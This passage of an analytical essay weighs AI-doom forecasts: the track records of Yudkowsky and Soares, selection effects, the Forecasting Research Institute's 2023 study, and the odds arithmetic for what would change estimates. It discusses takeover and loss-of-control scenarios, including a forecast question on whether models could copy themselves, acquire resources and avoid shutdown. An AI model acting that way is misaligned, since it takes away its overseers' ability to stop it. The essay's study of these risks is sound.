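Yudkowsky was also surprised by how AI developed. In the 2021 conversations he told Ngo that GPT-3 was real evidence of AI "advancing faster than I expected", and credited Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, with something like a prediction of it. Asked whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI, he said that none especially came to mind, and that his view of the future didn't imply he should know such things, except in rare flashes.

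Yudkowsky blamed his failure to foresee the gains from sheer computing power on a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that AI would not improve quickly. Yudkowsky answered with his most powerful argument, which was about self-improvement, and did not consider that Hanson might be wrong for a duller reason. He said he had paid too much attention to an audience that agreed with Hanson. He told Ngo that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong "in similar ways" (Ngo and Yudkowsky).

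That mistake made Yudkowsky expect slower progress than occurred, so it is little reason to think he overestimates the danger. Another of his remarks erred in the opposite direction. Ngo had asked about a future in which AI brought a century of change within a decade and made people ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect anything close to that, and wrote, "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized."

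Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Arizona at the time, and its cars now carry paying passengers in several large American cities, so the remark was wrong on any ordinary reading. It should not count as a confident forecast that failed, because Yudkowsky softened it within months. In a comment dated November 14, 2021, he called it "incautiously put" and suggested replacing "expect" with "would very tentatively guess". But he did write "expect" about the end of the world when he meant a tentative guess, which is worth remembering when he and his colleagues use similar words without giving a number.

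He also expected AI to get from ordinary to brilliant faster than it has, having long argued that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is small on any sensible scale of intelligence. By 2021 he thought the gap was a little wider than he had believed, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. He still thought it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies but were not very good at science. People have now had fluent chatbots for about four years, and AI only recently began doing useful research. Whether that is a long time depends on the purpose, but it is a substantial period for alignment researchers who want to study weaker AI.

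### Forecasts that held up

His better guesses got less attention. When Ngo pressed him for a technology that might arrive before the end of the world, he said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that talked in an impressively human way, because nobody needs a regulator's permission to release one. Ngo had expected something more advanced. In 2025 xAI released an animated companion of almost exactly this kind.

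Ngo and Yudkowsky both guessed that mathematics would need less deep thought than science. Ngo predicted that it would be like Go. Yudkowsky had the same sense, although he pointed out that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts containing mathematical results from one of its models. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses this collection, among other subjects.

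In the same conversation Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, compared a possible AI treaty to the ban on biological weapons, which countries signed although it had no means of checking whether anyone obeyed. He imagined countries similarly signing "a nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles" and then building AGI in dangerous ways anyway. Yudkowsky called this incredibly plausible. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 fits the first half of this scenario fairly well, except that companies signed it instead of countries.

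He also expected world output to keep growing on its old trend until the world ended, because rules and bureaucracy would stop people from using AI for large projects such as building houses. Nothing has obviously refuted this, but the forecast is hard to score because it can't be confirmed unless the world ends, and a boom could refute it at any time before then.

Yudkowsky considered no other trend nearly as unmanageable as AGI, though critics sometimes think he sees disaster everywhere. Ngo thought that if Yudkowsky had been told in the 1930s how the next eighty years of nuclear weapons would go, he would have called the true story "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky answered "Mmmmmmaybe". He agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, and said this was because nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war. But he also said that he was more optimistic than most people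 about global warming and less worried about biotechnology than many of his peers (Ngo and Yudkowsky).

Ngo's example is still a useful warning. He imagined the earlier Yudkowsky arguing that thirty years after the first nuclear bomb, anyone would be able to build one in their back yard, and admitted that he could not have answered the argument at the time. People learned only later that making bomb fuel takes large, conspicuous plants, which governments can watch. Ngo expects similar details about AI to give people more ways to control it, though he thinks controlling it will be harder because AI is so much more useful than a bomb.

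This record is too mixed and too thin to support much trust by itself. Under Laplace's rule, applied to arguments instead of failures of alignment, somebody with no other information would have to see six sweeping arguments in a row come true before giving the next one an 87 percent chance. Events overtook Yudkowsky's largest previous argument about AI, the one about self-improvement, before anyone could test it. If that lowers somebody's trust in the case for doom from 87 to 75 percent, their overall estimate of doom comes to 82 percent if they give doom a 30 percent chance should the argument be wrong, and 89 percent if they give it a 60 percent chance.

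### Who is left at the end of a long argument

People who have spent years studying the case for doom tend to be more worried than AI researchers in general. Pessimists can take this as evidence that the case holds up under scrutiny. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suspects a selection effect. Readers drop out at each step of a long argument, so those who reach the end and go on to work on the problem are the ones who happened to find every step convincing.

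If 1,000 people read a six-step argument, and 70 percent of those still reading accept each step, about 118 will accept the whole argument. They will be sincere, agree with one another, and know the subject better than the people who left. A bad argument could produce the same kind of group. If only 60 percent accepted each step, about 47 people would still accept the whole argument. The number of people who gave up along the way would be better evidence of the argument's quality, but nobody counts them.

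Sempere also complained that when someone gives a reason why AI might not be catastrophic, pessimists often offer a rebuttal, which might be anything from wrong to very compelling, and then treat it as justifying the maximum probability of doom. He thought Soares's essay on the many things that must go right was a good statement of what Soares believed, but not a case for believing it.

Bensinger asked Sempere for an example of a rebuttal he thought was wrong. He also asked whether Sempere was accusing him or Soares of assigning the maximum probability to doom, or of reasoning in black and white, and if so, why. Both questions are reasonable, since it is hard to defend yourself against a complaint about a general pattern, and Soares gives survival a probability of almost 10 percent. But the selection effect would work even if Sempere could not name a bad rebuttal, because the rebuttals would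 look good to everyone who had stayed.

Some evidence suggests that selection effects can be strong. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average, about three times the mean among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the question's wording and the two-year gap probably contributed.

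The alarming estimates from inside AI companies also come from a selected group. In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who usually avoids giving interviewers a figure, said at least 10 percent and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

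Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly went higher still, to 70 percent within three years, if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, whose 2023 figures were lower, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people see unreleased systems, so their fears deserve more weight than those of a self-selected audience, but none of these estimates is above 90 percent either.

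Selection also probably removes some pessimists from surveys of AI researchers, because someone convinced that building advanced AI will kill everyone is less likely to train models for a living.

In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, including leaders of the field, estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent, counting every cause, not just AI. People at such a summit should be more worried than most. These attendees had heard the long arguments, and many had built careers on the problem, but most still put the danger far below Soares's estimate.

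How much this should matter to a pessimist depends on how she weighs other people's judgment against her own. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends distinguishing the estimate you reach on your own judgment from the one you reach after taking into account the views of equally well-informed people. It suggests publishing the first, so that others can combine many opinions without counting any of them twice. Some of the pessimists' figures may be of this first kind, in which case they are not what the pessimists would conclude after considering other people's views.

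Suppose a pessimist independently estimates the probability of catastrophe at 95 percent, while her well-informed peers put it at 25. If she averages the two estimates as log odds, so that 19:1 for and 19:1 against would cancel out, and weights them equally, she ends up at about 72 percent. To stay above 90, she would have to give her own judgment more than four times the weight of theirs. Yudkowsky would probably accept that weighting, since he thinks most of the field reasons badly about AI. Readers who can't independently check whether he is right have much less reason to accept it.

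## What observations would lower the pessimists' estimates

Readers who can't tell whether the pessimists' judgment deserves more weight than their peers' can still ask what would change the pessimists' minds. Soares, Yudkowsky and Harms have each answered this, though mostly in passing.

### What they have named

In 2021 Soares told Carlsmith that AGI arriving after 2070 would improve humanity's odds. He also listed narrow AI that designed world-saving technology without general planning among the least unlikely ways for things to turn out well. Carlsmith called such systems "sphexish", after a wasp that repeats its nesting routine mechanically. But most of Soares's hope came from surprises he had not thought of, according to *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

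Soares doubted that narrow AI could design working molecular machines. Suppose engineers train a model to predict how proteins interact and score it by how close it places each atom to its real position. Most of the atoms are in the middle of some enormous enzyme, and only a couple are at the binding site, where the reaction the engineers need either happens or doesn't. Minimizing the average error will mostly improve the model's predictions for atoms that make no difference. Soares argued that a useful system has to concentrate on the questions that decide whether the machine works, and he counts that as planning. So an excellent protein predictor would not change his mind, but a program that kept producing working machines and never planned about anything else presumably would.

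Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about how useful partial success would be. Soares thought that getting 90 percent of the way to a working design would let people do many impressive things but would not get them 90 percent of the way to saving the world. Carlsmith pointed out that aeroplanes started out poor and steadily improved. If he is right, people would see this way of avoiding catastrophe develop years in advance.

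In July 2022 Soares, posting as So8res, based his confidence in catastrophe mainly on humanity's incompetence, and he did not think more alarm would fix it. After the 2012 presidential election he had been cautiously optimistic that pressure from American voters would make both parties more sensible, but the 2016 election did not bear this out. By 2022 he expected a shaken world to end up in "some even stranger state". Another of his ways out, copying human brains into computers before AGI, has its own dangers.

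Yudkowsky was hoping for a miracle he could not describe in advance, but his history suggests that events are more likely than arguments to change his mind. When Ngo asked in 2021 whether Christiano's case for gradual progress had done so, Yudkowsky did not remember it moving him at all, but he said he had "shifted a lot" over the game-playing program AlphaZero and the rise of deep learning. He thought anyone with real information about what kind of breakthrough might lead to AGI should tell very few people (Ngo and Yudkowsky). If researchers follow that advice, the public might not hear about a favourable breakthrough until long afterwards.

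Harms, who hopes for a global ban, wants companies to slow down sharply until researchers like him are "less confused and helpless", so reports from those researchers that they understand the problem better would also be grounds for lowering his estimate.

| Observation | Who named it | Kind | Visible before superintelligence exists? | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity quickly becomes much more competent about AGI | Soares, 2022 | Political | Yes | Short pauses, a voluntary accord and US-China talks; no binding US federal law |
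| A global ban that lasts long enough for alignment to catch up | Harms, after the 2025 book | Political | Yes | No ban |
| AGI arrives after 2070 | Soares, 2021 | Technical | Only by waiting, though forecasts may change sooner | Surveyed researchers gave even odds of machines able to do every task by 2042 |
| Narrow AI that does not plan designs world-saving technology | Soares, 2021 | Technical | Yes | Nobody has done it |
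| People copy a human brain into a computer before AGI | Soares, 2022 | Technical | Yes | Nobody has done it |
| About a hundred fairly independent plans address the hard part of alignment | Soares, 2022 | Technical | Yes | He counted about three in 2022 that addressed part of it |
| Alignment researchers become much less confused | Harms, after the 2025 book | Technical | Yes | Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence |
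| A favourable surprise that people are ready to use | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2021 | Unforeseen | Perhaps | Unknown |

Most of these developments would make people safer without showing that the pessimists were wrong about superintelligence. A global ban would lower the chance of doom, but Yudkowsky and Soares could still hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. If superintelligence arrived late, people would have more time to work on alignment, but alignment might still be as hard as the pessimists think. Only the success of narrow AI would directly contradict their theory, because it would show that a system can do such difficult work without being a planner, which Yudkowsky claims is impossible.

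### Yudkowsky's list of good endings

Yudkowsky also wrote a longer list for Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a play-money betting market on what the reason will be if AGI turns out "okay". He counts an outcome as okay only if existing humans do not die or suffer some other awful fate and the future reaches at least 20 percent of the value it could have had.

Traders bet only on what would explain an okay outcome, so their prices don't measure how likely one is. In one copy of the market, with 559 traders, the leading answer, at 17 percent, was that something "just works", such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being kind. Someone who puts the chance of an okay outcome at 5 percent and accepts that price would give this answer less than a 1 percent chance of coming true.

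The next highest-priced answers were that alignment is easier on the first critical try than Yudkowsky predicts, at 15 percent, and that AI successfully does people's alignment work for them, at 13 percent. Together with the top answer, they account for 45 percent of the traders' probability. Researchers could find encouraging signs of all three in advance, such as Chen and colleagues' results with automated researchers, but nobody could confirm any of them until a superintelligence existed and people were still alive.

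Other answers would be easier to notice in advance. AI might improve so gradually that people learn to fix each problem before the next becomes deadly. Somebody might discover a kind of AI that is much easier to align than today's networks. Early AGIs might realize that they could not align their own successors, and so work honestly with people on the problem. The two answers about humanity deliberately delaying AI had only 12 percent between them, so the traders expected much less from a delay than MIRI does. In a copy of the Manifold market with 593 traders, gradual progress had 18 percent and "something wonderful" that nobody had listed had 16 percent, up from 8 percent each.

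Yudkowsky warned readers not to be impressed by the length of his list, because splitting only the good endings into many cases makes them look too likely, which is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Likewise, listing eight possible observations in the table above does not make it likely that any of them will occur.

### Twenty-two people look for a question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the Forecasting Research Institute's more systematic search for observations that would change people's minds. In April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most of them were safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well.

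The participants talked for eight weeks on an online forum and in video calls. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize that person's view and look for events that would change their own. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They and the organizers produced about 250 ideas, which the organizers narrowed down to 33 questions for quick forecasts and a few that participants spent about an hour on. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened.

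An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than doom, which also includes a permanent loss of control that large numbers of people survive.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
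| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned participants' estimates changed only slightly, and the sceptics were responsible for little of that change. Six participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the public and political response to AI. One went from 60 percent to 30, partly because a slowdown seemed more likely. That is a large change for two months of news, and it supports Soares's claim that his estimate depends on how competent people turn out to be.

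Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two groups disagreed. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, the answers mostly matched. Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

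The two groups were closer still when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters that included very low human well-being. The concerned group's median estimate was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how quickly change will come.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between opponents' estimates was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. The Hugging Face attack does not settle the question, because breaking into a company does not show that an AI could survive attempts to shut it down.

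One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the result should worry the concerned group. He argued that a long argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. Another reader had suggested that the concerned group relies on long arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Both points are fair, but the second only explains why the argument is long and doesn't make it more reliable.

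### Nineteen to one

A person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95 percent is giving odds of 19:1. To lower that estimate to 50 percent, an observation must be 19 times as likely in a world where people survive as in one headed for catastrophe. To lower it to 10 percent, the observation must be 171 times as likely.

Nobody in the study was above 65 percent, even at the start, so it did not measure what would move the near-certain pessimists. But the concerned group's answers imply likelihood ratios, which anyone can apply to a higher starting point. For example, a drop from 25 percent to 2 percent takes the odds from 1:3 to 1:49, a ratio of about 16. The last column below applies each ratio to someone at 95 percent. The results are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people.

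| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens, according to the concerned group | Their estimate of catastrophe if it does (25% before) | Likelihood ratio in favour of survival | Where 95% would end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people who have thought carefully agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 16 | 54% |
| At least three of Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 5.2 | 78% |
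| A capable language model never describes violence, whatever anyone types | 10% | 8% | 3.8 | 83% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3.4 | 85% |
| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 1.6 | 92% |

Even an agreed theoretical solution would leave the pessimist's estimate slightly above 50 percent. Two events together might lower it further. A pause and a change of mind among the researchers would have a combined ratio of almost 18 if they were independent. But the researchers might have changed their minds because of the pause, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations.

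The most informative question for the concerned group was whether the five researchers would change their minds, and for the sceptics it was whether superforecasters would. Learning from people whose judgment you trust is sensible, but someone in the group has to notice new evidence first. Christiano sounded more alarmed about the near future in November 2026, so he seems unlikely to be among the first to halve his estimate.

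A lasting ban could lower a pessimist's estimate much more than a six-month pause. Suppose she thinks there is a 96 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 99 percent chance that it would then cause doom, which gives an overall estimate of 95 percent. If a new treaty led her to think there was an even chance that nobody would ever build it, her estimate would fall to just under 50 percent. But she would have to believe that the treaty would hold permanently. A treaty can also be a bad sign because, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, governments might pass strong rules in response to AI that had already become frightening.

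A similar change in humanity's competence might also be enough. In the earlier example with six requirements, someone who became certain that the world was competent would put ruin at about 26 percent. Soares did not say how far AGI arriving after 2070 would lower his estimate. The theoretical solution is the only technical observation with a measured ratio close to 19, and the people who gave that ratio thought it 95 percent likely that nobody would find such a solution by 2030.

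### Can anything refute the argument in time?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the pessimists' claims can't be falsified. If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to record that the pessimists were right. Until someone builds one, pessimists can say that the danger is still ahead. Only a superintelligence that leaves people alive could refute them directly, and that evidence would come too late to guide the decision to build it.

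Pessimists reply that an irreversible event can't be tested directly. This is true, and it applies to optimists too, since nobody can directly check that a superintelligence is safe without taking the risk. But indirect tests are often possible. A chemist can test a slice of a wild mushroom for poison without anyone eating it. Pessimists should therefore say which indirect test results would lower their estimates for AI.

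Survival is weak evidence against the pessimists. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom within fifty years at 95 percent, spread evenly across those years. After ten safe years her estimate should fall to 94 percent, after 25 to 90, and after 40 to 79. It would not reach 50 percent until fewer than three years remained. If she had instead put the same 95 percent on doom within ten years, her estimate would fall to 90 percent after only five, so a pessimist who names an early date takes a much bigger risk of being proved wrong.

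Yudkowsky has made one bet with a deadline. Caplan (2017), an economist who thought the fear of AI catastrophe fanciful, paid him $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world.

The bet is weak evidence of how confident Yudkowsky was. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, so someone willing to borrow at that rate could have accepted even if he thought doom impossible. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2 percent above inflation, he would have expected to gain only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35 percent. A win for Caplan would also be only slight evidence against Soares's forecast of ruin "in our lifetimes."

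Critics sometimes take the rarity of mind-changing observations as a sign of dogmatism, but anyone who is consistent and nearly certain has to think them rare. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Let q be the chance that a pessimist at 95 percent will see something that brings her down to 50. Even if everything else she might see would make her certain of doom, she needs

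q × 0.50 + (1 − q) × 1 ≥ 0.95

so q can be at most 10 percent. If she expected to see such evidence more often than that, she should already have lowered her estimate. The same rule binds the sceptics. Someone at 0.1 percent cannot consistently think it more than 10 percent likely that they will one day be above 1 percent.

The complaint is more convincing about particular parts of the case. Harms thinks clean test results would not show that today's models are aligned, so tests are very unlikely to persuade him. Carlsmith asked Soares how his pessimism would change if AI improved more slowly, or if it were harder for one system to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Soares replied that the case that a system could gain such an advantage by thinking alone looked open-and-shut to him. He could have named an observation that would weaken that case, such as AI systems far better than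 any human scientist still needing years of visible laboratory work to build something new.

He came closer to offering a test while moderating the conversation between Yudkowsky and Ngo. He suggested that much of their disagreement depended on whether there would be a fairly long period in which people could study AI that was not yet dangerous and learn to align it. People can watch for such a period before superintelligence exists. Each year that very capable AI stays under control would count a little against the pessimists, and more if researchers used the time to solve problems that also arise in stronger systems.

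### What would raise a low estimate

The median sceptic in the study would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if METR found that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The estimate would rise to 1.3 percent if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Sceptics would also worry more if AI deliberately swung a democratic election, or if superforecasters became nearly sure that a technology able to kill everyone would exist by 2100.

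These are large changes in relative terms, but they leave the sceptics a long way from the pessimists. Two deadly attacks would multiply a sceptic's odds of catastrophe by about 13, while going from 0.1 to 90 percent requires multiplying them by about 9,000. Three independent pieces of evidence as strong as the attacks would bring a sceptic from 0.1 to about 70 percent, and a fourth would bring them above 95. A sceptic could therefore reasonably remain unconvinced after one frightening incident, but someone who was still at 1 percent after several unrelated ones would be ignoring evidence.

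Some events that are prominent in public debate would not change the estimate of the median member of either group. These include American economic growth averaging 4 percent a year until 2030, AI writing published review articles and popular apps on its own, and a US law requiring companies to test AI before deploying it. Among the concerned, a declared war of at least a year between major powers would raise the median estimate from 25 to 40 percent.

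The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if escalating attacks happened was 37 percent in a ten-minute forecast, but 17 percent in a version of the question that people had about an hour to consider. Such attacks would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting, and people who had thought about AI risk for years were not sure which effect would be larger.

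Most of the study's questions can be answered in 2030, the year Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan ends. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever group forecasts 2030 better.
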